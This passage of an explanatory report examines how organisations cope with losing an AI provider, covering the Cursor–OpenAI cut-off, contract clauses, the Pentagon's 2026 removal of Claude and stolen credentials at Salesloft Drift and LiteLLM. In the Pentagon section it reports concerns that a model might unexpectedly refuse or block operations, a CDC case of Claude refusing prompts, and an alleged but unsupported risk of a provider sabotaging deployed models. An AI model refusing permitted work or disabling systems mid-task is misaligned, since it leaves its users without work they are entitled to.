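Users' own API keys were the other protection. A developer with an OpenAI account can paste an API key from that account into Cursor's settings, and OpenAI then bills the developer directly. OpenAI also told Cursor users they could install its Codex extension in the editor or connect an account with a cloud reseller or gateway. A direct contract with each user makes misuse easier for OpenAI to trace.

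In Cursor, a user's own key works only for chat and for agents that run on the developer's machine. It does not cover autocomplete, automatic model selection, scheduled automations or cloud agents. A Cursor forum thread, *Please describe how OpenAI keys is working*, explains that some features rely on models available only through Cursor. After a cut-off, a developer with their own key could have kept using OpenAI's models for chat and local agents, but cloud agents would have had to change models.

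Developers who use their own API key pay OpenAI's API prices on top of any Cursor subscription, and they have another credential to protect. In this case the software holding the key had just changed owners, which is a good reason to give the key a low spending limit and use it for nothing else.

Many companies do not know which AI provider the software they buy depends on. OmbuLabs recommends checking the vendor's published list of subprocessors, the companies it sends customers' data to. If a vendor says it uses several providers, the customer should ask which one runs the feature it needs.

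### Notice, termination and suspension

Whether a notice period is long enough depends on how long the customer needs to move. The insurer's plan for a retired model took 40 days, with 30 for testing and ten for moving the claims. If it also had to find a new provider, a security review and contract negotiations might add 45 days:

45 + 30 + 10 = 85 days

That is nine days more than Cursor got. With a second provider already under contract, the insurer would have 36 days to spare. Five days would be too short with or without that contract, and only a backup that was already running would help.

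Published retirement policies offer no protection here, because Anthropic was not retiring the models that Windsurf lost. The insurer needs a notice period in its own contract that applies when the provider ends the relationship.

The insurer also has to check every ground on which the provider may leave. A contract might require six months' notice to end it without a reason, but only 30 days after a breach and none if the provider believes the customer is a competitor. The insurer should plan for the shortest of these periods. If the provider alleges a breach, the insurer can ask for written reasons and time to fix the problem, often called a cure period.

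Suspension is faster than termination. The provider stops the service but leaves the contract in force, for example because it suspects abuse or an attack. Providers have good reason to want this power, and a customer is unlikely to negotiate it away. The insurer can still ask that a suspension apply only to the key or user involved, so that one compromised test account does not stop the claims desk from working. The insurer should also have the name of someone at the provider who can review the decision the same day.

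The amount of service matters as much as the right to it. Windsurf lost capacity, and a provider could cause the same trouble by leaving an account open but lowering its limits. A useful clause requires the provider to supply the agreed number of tokens per minute at the agreed price until the last day of service. It could also cover any new model the provider sells to the public during the notice period. A provider worried about distillation will probably refuse that, as OpenAI did with Astra, but the insurer would then at least know that its models could fall behind while it waits.

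### Change of control

How much warning a customer gets depends on the details of the change-of-control clause. The parties have to define control, which might mean more than half of the voting shares, and choose the event that lets the provider end the contract. For Cursor, that event could have been the option in April, the agreement in June or the completion in August. A customer should ask for completion, because many purchases collapse, as OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf did. It can also ask that the clause apply only to buyers who compete with the provider, and that the right expire if the provider does not use it within, say, 30 days.

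A short window pushes the provider to give notice before it has had time to judge the new owner. For the customer, this is still better than a right that never expires.

Customers have more time to prepare if they start planning at the news of a purchase instead of waiting for the provider's notice. SpaceX's option became public 128 days before OpenAI's notice and 204 days before the proposed cut-off. The dependency inventory should therefore record who owns each supplier, and a reported sale should prompt a review.

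An insurer can also lose its provider because of who owns the insurer. According to OmbuLabs, Anthropic changed its terms in September 2025 to refuse service to companies more than 50% owned by entities based in countries such as China, wherever those companies operate. An insurer considering a new majority shareholder should check its AI contracts before the sale. It may also want a right to leave early, without a penalty, if a rival buys its provider.

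Companies that used Cursor had no say in its contract with OpenAI. They could only negotiate terms with Cursor, such as a promise to pass on any termination notice within two days and to refund part of the subscription if a named model became unavailable. The EU's rules on changing cloud providers would not have helped, because they protect customers only when the customer chooses to leave.

### What the customer can take away

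Transition help usually means continued service for a fixed time after the contract ends, and sometimes support from the provider's engineers. OpenAI said it was ready to "go above and beyond" for Cursor's developers and published instructions for the alternatives, but that offer was voluntary. A transition clause should state how long the service continues, at what price and with how much capacity. The clause may not help much if the provider no longer trusts the customer, so the insurer should plan to move without the provider's help.

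Getting data back is easier if the insurer keeps copies from the start. It should be able to export its uploaded documents, conversation records, test results and stored instructions in a format other software can read, and then have the provider delete the originals. Someone should test the export while the relationship is good. OmbuLabs warns that regaining access to a model through one's own API key does not restore the conversations staff saved or the custom assistants they built inside a tool.

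Customers normally cannot download a fine-tuned model, but the insurer can realistically ask the provider to keep running it until the transition period ends. That gives the insurer time to train a replacement and compare the two.

Service credits are discounts on the bill when a service misses its promised availability. If the insurer pays £20,000 a month for its models and a bad outage entitles it to a 10% credit, it gets £2,000 off its bill. If 100 handlers each settle 45 fewer claims that day, the credit comes to about 44p for each delayed claim. The insurer may get no credit after a lawful termination, since the provider owes no service after the end date.

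A customer who wins a claim for breach of any of these clauses typically gets money, months or years later, and contracts often cap the amount. A court can sometimes order a provider to continue the service temporarily, but a company should not count on getting such an order within five days.

### Was it wasteful to move early?

A company that left OpenAI's models in September because of the notice might feel foolish in December. It had paid for tests, new contracts and retraining, while companies that did nothing kept the old models and then received Astra. There had been signs that the dispute might end this way, since OpenAI called the date "proposed" and Truell said on the first day that the companies were talking.

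But the outcome alone does not show that moving was a mistake, since nobody knew it in September. Assume that testing a replacement and signing a standby contract costs the insurer £20,000, that moving the work costs another £60,000, and that a cut-off without any preparation would cost £300,000 in delays. If *p* is the chance that the cut-off happens, the expected costs are:

| Choice | Expected cost |
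|---|---|
| Do nothing | £300,000 × p |
| Prepare, and move only if the cut-off happens | £20,000 + £60,000 × p |
| Prepare and move at once | £80,000 |

Preparing costs less than doing nothing once *p* is above about 8%, and a reasonable person reading OpenAI's notice would have put *p* well above that. Preparing and waiting also costs less than moving immediately, unless the cut-off is certain.

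Waiting was risky because OpenAI announced its extension only when the deadline arrived. An insurer that needs ten days to move its claims would have had to start by 2 November, and would have spent the £60,000 before learning that it didn't need to. A developer who could pick another model from a menu could have waited until the last afternoon. The amount of money a reversal wastes therefore depends largely on how fast the customer can switch, which is another reason to rehearse the switch and make it faster.

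Supporters of keeping alternative providers usually answer the charge of waste by arguing that even unused alternatives improve a customer's bargaining position. Cursor's case partly supports this. It already offered Claude, Gemini and Grok, so it could negotiate for three months without interrupting its service, while OpenAI risked losing revenue and a place in a popular tool. However, nobody has published an account of the talks, and the new agreement includes the protections over outputs that OpenAI had wanted. Faisal argues that losing the GPT-6 models would have put Cursor at a sharp disadvantage, so SpaceX also needed a deal. Windsurf had fewer good alternatives. It regained access after the buyer changed, and there is no sign that bargaining was the reason.

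The argument is also weaker for a typical customer than for Cursor. OpenAI would be unlikely to change its policy towards SpaceX because one insurer had tested Claude. A tested alternative mainly helps the insurer keep processing claims, and perhaps get a better price at the next renewal.

Most of the preparation remains useful after a reversal. The regression tests, exported prompts and standby contract will help in the next dispute, which could easily come because SpaceX still owns both Grok and the tool that resells OpenAI's models. Signing a three-year commitment with another provider in September to escape the cut-off would have been an expensive mistake, because the cut-off was still under negotiation.

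## A provider barred by its customer: the Pentagon's removal of Claude, 2026

A customer can also drop a provider and then find that leaving takes longer than it expected. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, ordered its staff and contractors to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days. Use seems to have ended about seven months later. Leaked memos and two lawsuits have made this the best-documented forced move away from an AI provider.

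### The dispute over permitted uses

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had used special government versions since March 2025 and signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million that July, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2026, Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

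In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons, which could select and fire at targets without human approval. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic, and that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that a senior official also objected to negotiating individual uses or having Claude unexpectedly block some of them.

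The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger or a necessity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

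### How the order moved down the hierarchy

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

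Many civilian agencies cut off access within days. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It would have been better to do that first. Cutting off access reveals who depends on a tool, because those users complain. Finding dependencies this way may be acceptable for a chat assistant, but it is dangerous for a missile-defence system.

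The Pentagon moved more slowly. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces the order through a series of memos:

| Date | Who gave the instruction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth, on social media | Six months, or about 27 August |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer | 180 days, or 2 September |
| 2 April | The chief information officer again | 180 days, or 29 September |
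| 21 May | The Air Force | Passed on the department's order |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory, to contractors | Report by 1 August, remove by 1 September |

The March and April memos were almost identical, but the April memo no longer described Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Nobody has explained the change, though it may have been a response to San Francisco judge Rita Lin's ruling for Anthropic a week earlier, at an early stage of the company's lawsuit.

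More than half of the 180 days had passed before some contractors received formal notice. The Air Force issued its order 49 days after 2 April, and the laboratory wrote to its contractors 49 days after that, on 9 July. The laboratory reserved the last 28 days for paperwork and contract changes, which left 54 days for the removal itself. Contractors had to complete their inventory in the first 23 of those days. Some had heard earlier through other channels, but any that first learned of the order on 9 July had less than a third of the official period for the removal.

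The March memo had tried to prevent this by giving contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). An insurer with several divisions could ask all of them, and its suppliers, for an inventory on the first day, while head office is still writing the detailed plan. The inventory will be useful even if the plan changes.

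In the first days, ten defence companies backed by the investor J2 Ventures began replacing Claude in their defence work without waiting for instructions, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Hegseth's post would have required much more, but the Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defence contracts, so the companies had already done roughly what the narrower rule required without giving up Claude in their work for other customers.

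### Finding Claude inside other companies' products

The Pentagon could list its own contracts with Anthropic, but much of its use of Claude came through other companies. Military users reached the government versions on partners' platforms, and contractors sold products that contained Claude or that they had used Claude to build. The best known was the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. The Pentagon uses it to combine intelligence and plan strikes. Someone using Maven might not know which company's model had summarised a report.

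The laboratory asked contractors to look for Anthropic's products and services anywhere in their systems. Breaking Defense notes that software companies subcontract to one another so often that a user may not be able to tell what an application relies on. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that contractors might struggle even to confirm that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

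Suppose a defence company that buys cover from the insurer asks it to certify that its claims software is free of Claude. The insurer would have to ask each software vendor about several possibilities:

- the application sends claims to Claude
- another company that supplies the vendor sends them to Claude
- the vendor's engineers used Claude to write some of the program
- the program contains open-source code that Anthropic published

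If Claude became unavailable, an application that sends claims to it, directly or through a supplier, would stop working properly, but code that Claude helped to write would keep running. A continuity plan can therefore leave out how the vendor wrote its program, although a legal ban might cover code written with Claude's help. Anyone who issues a ban should say which uses it covers, or suppliers will interpret it differently.

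The insurer can find some dependencies itself by checking its network records for connections from its own machines to Anthropic, and its bills and stored keys for accounts that staff have opened. These checks will not reveal requests that a vendor's server sends to Claude, so the insurer has to trust the vendor's answer about those.

The March memo required contractors to certify full compliance, but an honest certificate can still be wrong. If the insurer collects certificates from 40 vendors, and each has a 5% chance of missing something, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is:

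1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%

The insurer should therefore test its most important applications as well as collect certificates. It can ask the vendor to block Claude in a test copy for an hour and see what fails. Future contracts could require vendors to name the models they use and announce any changes, which would give the insurer a starting point for its next inventory.

### Which systems to clear first

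The March memo told officials to prioritise systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. A company would usually replace a model in the reverse order. The insurer would normally move claim summaries first, learn from the mistakes, and leave payments until last.

The order in which an organisation should remove a supplier's product from its systems depends on why it is leaving. If it fears that the supplier might sabotage the product, it should start with critical systems, where every extra day of use is dangerous. If it is only losing access, rushing to change a critical system may be more dangerous than leaving the product there for longer. The Pentagon cited the risk of sabotage. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

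The evidence for this was weak. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model after the Pentagon had installed it, and the government later stopped relying on the claim that it could. The instruction to begin with nuclear weapons made sense if the threat was real, but the government could not support that threat in court. A planner given such an instruction should check the evidence behind it before deciding how much testing to give up for speed.

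An insurer that suddenly distrusts its provider could prioritize the payment agent by cancelling its bank token the same day, then take the time to test a replacement model properly.

### Exemptions

The chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, reserved the right to grant exemptions to herself. She would consider them only for activities that met three conditions:

- the activity was critical to a mission and directly supported national security operations
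- no viable alternative existed
- the unit that asked had submitted a comprehensive plan to reduce the risk

Turner expected "a flurry of waiver requests". The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many it received or granted.

Giving one person the decision keeps the standard consistent and stops each unit from declaring its own work too important to change, but requests can pile up near the deadline. The requirement for "no viable alternative" is strict, since a rival model usually exists. How strict depends on whether "viable" means that a replacement is for sale, or that somebody has tested it on the task and approved it for the network. In March, no other company had a model on the classified systems, so many units could have argued that they had no alternative yet.

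For the insurer, an exemption should record who owns the system, which replacements staff have tested, how they failed, and what limits apply in the meantime. A system that reads claim histories might keep the old model for three more months, provided it cannot write to the database. The exemption should also have an end date, so that the insurer doesn't depend indefinitely on a model that its official inventory lists as removed.

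### Approving and testing the replacements

A new provider needs security approval as well as a good model to work on a classified network. Anthropic's vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance had taken 18 months. A company that began the same vetting on 6 March 2026 and took as long would have finished in September 2027, a year after the deadline. The Pentagon therefore had to choose companies that had already made progress with their approvals, or speed up the process. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon soon after the talks with Anthropic failed.

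Each version of a model then needs its own approval. The court record describes the procedure for Claude. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the model's security, then give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback but does not run the tests. In June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). No published account gives the test results or the pass mark.

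The Pentagon had a large advantage over most customers because its copies of Claude would keep working until it removed them. It could move one system at a time and keep the old model running until the new one was ready. Customers who lost Fable 5 to the June export-control order had only hours to move. A company that rents a model by the request would need a transition clause in its contract to get similar time.

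Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or requests.

Michael's forecast required the remaining work to move at about the average speed so far. The Pentagon had taken 188 days from the first memo to move 90%, so at the same pace the last 10% would take:

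10 ÷ (90 ÷ 188) ≈ 21 days

He had 20 days left. But the last systems in a migration are often the hardest, because teams postpone those with the most connections to other software. An insurer in the same position should estimate the time for each remaining system separately.

### What the move cost

No total cost for the migration appears to be public. The $200 million agreement roughly shows what the Pentagon had planned to spend with Anthropic, but most of the cost of leaving would come from testing, rewriting, training and the time of contractors who had to search their own products.

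A small example shows why price lists are a poor guide. Suppose the insurer has 20 systems to move, and each needs 20 days of staff time at £500 a day. It also pays a second provider £20,000 a month for two months while both models run:

20 × 20 × £500 + 2 × £20,000 = £240,000

Staff time accounts for £200,000 of that, or five-sixths. The insurer could negotiate a cheaper model and still find the move expensive.

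The loss of quality is also hard to measure from public statements. Michael said the transition had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that they found xAI's Grok faster than both. He was defending his department's policy and gave no test results. Another official, speaking anonymously, said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which offered no API access, no way to build agents and no connection to email. Because a better model would not have fixed those limits, the comparison is not strong evidence against the replacements.

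### When the Pentagon stopped using Claude

Accounts of Claude's removal differ. On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Pentagon officials told the BBC that they had stopped using Anthropic's products, but several of the BBC's sources said that Claude had remained in use until early October, including in operations against Iran. A former defence official told the BBC that such systems are not "plug and play" and that removing them is painful. A Taiwanese account of the BBC's report adds that the complexity of some systems prolonged their use of Claude (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*).

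These accounts are partly compatible. Maven could have moved in the summer while other systems kept Claude until October, as part of the remaining 10% or under an exemption. If the BBC's sources are right, though, some wartime use continued past the 29 September deadline.

The claim that the change had no operational impact is harder to accept. Palantir sells Maven and benefits if customers believe that switching models is easy. Neither Sankar, the Pentagon nor the critics have published figures such as the time taken to produce an intelligence summary before and after the change. To avoid the same argument, the insurer should record the number of claims each handler processes, the error rate and the backlog for a month before its move, and compare them with the month after.

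Logs of the last request that each system sent to the old provider would settle any dispute about when use ended.

### Planning while two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the use of each law in a different court. It challenged the use of a defence procurement law before Judge Lin in San Francisco, and the use of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

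Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported.

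On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and had given it no proper chance to respond first. She also found that the law was aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems, not at a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin struck down the designation and the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and blocked the government-wide ban.

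That ruling came five days before the research laboratory's removal deadline, but contractors still had to remove Claude from their defence work because the designation under the 2018 law was still in force. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin also left the Pentagon free to choose another provider. A contractor who read only the headlines might have stopped removing Claude.

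On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might stop unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

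Customers have reason to worry about unexpected refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to solve the problem. Such refusals are different from sabotage, and a customer can find most of them by testing. The two courts disagreed partly over whether the power to exclude a supplier should cover refusals as well as sabotage.

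On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

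Through all of this, a contractor's position changed less than the news suggested:

| | From 27 August | From 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's own systems | Removal continues | Removal continues |
| Contractors' work for the Pentagon | Claude still barred | Claude still barred |
| Contractors' work for other customers | Claude allowed | Claude allowed |

A contractor that wanted to keep Claude for its civilian customers had to separate their work from its Pentagon work. The insurer could face the same problem if one client forbids a provider that the insurer uses for everyone else. It would need to label that client's claims, send them through a separate gateway route with its own keys, and block the forbidden provider on that route. The block must also cover failover, or an outage at the permitted provider could send the claims to the forbidden one.

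It also makes sense to do the reversible work first. Switching a system to another model is fairly easy to undo if the insurer keeps its old prompts and tests, which a ban on the provider's products would normally allow. Deleting a fine-tuned model is much harder to reverse, and can often wait until the appeal is over. But the insurer should not delay the removal in the hope of winning. It will have missed the deadline if it loses, and the customer may refuse to take the product back even if the insurer wins.

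### Later policy on depending on one vendor

On 5 June 2026, while the removal was still under way, President Trump signed new rules for AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors. Michael said in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any provider might fall behind its rivals.

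The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's approval. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a bar on companies disabling models already in use. Such a rule would protect a customer whose provider runs the model remotely. It would have made little difference to the February dispute, because Anthropic already could not switch off the Pentagon's copies.

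Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. They may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The one-year limit is an improvement on the March memo's published terms, which set no maximum length for an exemption. However, the termination rule works against the aim of having several vendors. If two of four providers refused a new contract term, the Pentagon might have to drop both at once, even if it had spread its work carefully among all four.

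Maven now offers models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and Sankar says users choose among them. Losing any one of these providers should do less damage than losing Anthropic did. But every Maven user reaches the models through Palantir, so a dispute with Palantir or a failure of its software could cut off access to all the models at once.

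## Compromised suppliers and stolen credentials: Salesloft Drift, LiteLLM and Hugging Face

An attacker who steals credentials from a supplier usually has no reason to interrupt the supplier's service, so customers may notice nothing for weeks. When they do respond, cancelling the stolen credentials can itself cause an outage. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, suppliers cancelled some of the exposed credentials and left customers to find and replace others.

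### Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat product, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many customers used OAuth to connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records. OAuth is a standard that lets one application act in an account on another without knowing the password. An administrator approves the connection once, and Salesforce issues Drift an access token and a refresh token. Drift held such tokens for hundreds of companies.

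According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intrusion began on 22 March 2025, and the attacker later took customers' tokens from Drift's cloud systems. Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts from about 8 August until at least 18 August. The attacker then searched the data for more credentials, such as passwords and AWS keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though some may not have lost any data.

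The table combines these dates with those in Salesforce's *Security Advisories*.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The intrusion begins |
| 8–18 August | The attacker copies data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| 27 August | Salesforce disables its connection to Drift |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the attacker also had email tokens, and Salesforce disables all Salesloft connections |
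| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesloft's connection to Salesforce returns, without Drift |
| 16 September | Drift returns, with some connections still off |

The revocation came 151 days after the intrusion began and 12 days after the first known thefts. In its notice that day, Salesloft incorrectly told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. The attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to get into a very small number of Google Workspace email accounts. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

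The notice of 20 August also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Those who did gave new tokens to a system that outside investigators had not yet examined. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired the following week, later dated the end of the intrusion to 5 September, the day Drift went offline. Clari/Salesloft reported in August that it saw no evidence of continuing malicious activity. The new tokens may therefore have been safe, but customers could not have known this when they reconnected.

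### What customers had to replace themselves

The most detailed customer report is from Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure and used Drift on its website. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days exploring it. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed what happened from other logs that survived.

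Salesloft revoked the tokens three days after that export. Three days later, Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare that the attack had affected it. Salesloft had published a notice on 20 August, but it gave Cloudflare no reason to think its own data was involved.

Customers sometimes paste keys and passwords into support cases. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 API tokens for its own services. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable these, because Cloudflare had issued them separately to its customers. Cloudflare replaced them between 26 and 29 August, at least nine days after the theft, and found no suspicious use of them. On 2 September it notified all the customers whose data the attacker had taken, and they had to replace any credentials for other companies' services that they had put in a support case.

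Some customers had also connected Drift to other applications with API keys. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but each customer had to revoke its own API keys in the other application's settings. According to Clari/Salesloft, the company was still reminding customers to do this when it announced that Drift would go offline.

Other Drift customers, including the search software company Elastic, received no notification from Salesloft. Elastic investigated anyway because it used Drift. Its Salesforce account was unharmed, but it found one email account exposed through Drift Email. An insurer whose response plan starts only when a supplier sends a warning would have missed the exposed account.

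### How different credentials end

An API key is a long random string that an application sends with each request. The service checks the key against its records, so deleting the record normally disables the key within seconds or minutes. Many keys have no expiry date, so a forgotten one can work for years.

With OAuth, an application gets new access tokens by sending its refresh token to the authorisation server. Applications that run on a company's own servers usually also have to send a client secret, which proves the application's identity. An attacker with both the refresh token and the client secret can keep getting new access tokens from anywhere. Changing the client secret therefore blocks stolen refresh tokens even if nobody has a full list of them.

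The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a standard way to revoke tokens in 2013, called RFC 7009. It works like this:

1. The application sends the token to the authorisation server's revocation address and identifies itself.
2. The server checks that it issued the token to that application.
3. The server cancels the token. If it is a refresh token, the server should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same approval, if it is able to.
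4. The server returns a success code.

The standard requires servers to be able to revoke refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. A server also returns the success code for an invalid token, so a script that sent a mistyped token would appear to have worked while the real token stayed active. The only good check is to try the old credential and confirm that it fails.

Under RFC 7009, the application that holds the token has to send the revocation request. In August 2025 that application was Drift, which had been compromised. Its customers could not send the request themselves and had to cut the connection through Salesforce's administration pages. The dependency inventory should record where to do this for each supplier and which staff member has the rights to do it.

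### Why a revoked token can keep working

Some access tokens are random strings that the service has to look up. Others are self-contained. They list the user, the permissions and the expiry time, and carry the authorisation server's digital signature. A service checks a self-contained token's signature and expiry time without contacting anyone, which is fast and works even when the authorisation server is down. But the service will not find out if someone has cancelled the token.

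Suppose the insurer revokes an agent's refresh token while its self-contained access token has 60 minutes left. If the claims database accepts five calls a second, a thief can still make up to:

60 × 60 × 5 = 18,000 calls

The simplest remedy is to issue shorter-lived tokens, though the application then has to refresh them more often and will stop working sooner if the authorisation server fails.

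Another option is token introspection, described in RFC 7662, a 2015 standard. The service checks each token it receives with the authorisation server to see whether it is still active. Checking on every call makes revocation take effect almost at once but slows each call. Many services therefore store the result for a short time, so a stolen token can keep working until the next check, even after it is revoked.

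With continuous access evaluation, the authorisation server notifies the service when something important changes, such as an administrator disabling an account, and the service then rejects the token before it expires. Both the server and the service have to support this. In Microsoft's version, the notification can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, and tokens can last up to 28 hours because the system no longer relies on early expiry to cut off access. The insurer should check that its agents' accounts qualify, since these systems often cover human users first.

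| How the service checks tokens | Longest use after revocation | Calls at five a second |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only, 60 minutes left | 60 minutes | 18,000 |
| Continuous access evaluation, slowest case | 15 minutes | 4,500 |
| Signature and expiry only, five-minute tokens | 5 minutes | 1,500 |
| Introspection, answer kept for one minute | 1 minute | 300 |

The export of Cloudflare's support cases took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, so even the five-minute token would have outlasted it. The attacker used a bulk export function, so the number of calls also understates the danger. A token that can't start a bulk export, or can read only recent cases, limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft in time.

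Restricting the network addresses from which a token works would also have helped. According to Clari/Salesloft, all genuine Drift traffic came from a known list of addresses. A customer whose Salesforce account accepted Drift's tokens only from that list would have blocked the attacker's known addresses. The list has to be exact, because one of the attacker's addresses belonged to AWS, which Drift also used, and a rule that allowed all of AWS would have let the attacker in.

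### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway that developers can run as a server or install as a package inside their own programs. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of the package, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index, where Python developers get most of their packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, including those in environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts). Applications often keep their API keys in these variables.

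Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, according to Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026). The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the package index, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's time is probably the most reliable, since PyPI carried out the quarantine. Automated build systems may download the same package many times a day, so there must be fewer victims than downloads.

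The difference matters to anyone checking old logs. LiteLLM advises users to check anything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, by which time it and PyPI had deleted the packages. A user-contributed scanning script on the same page checks only up to 12:44. If PyPI's period also began at 10:39, the quarantine came at 13:11, and the script would miss the last 27 minutes before it.

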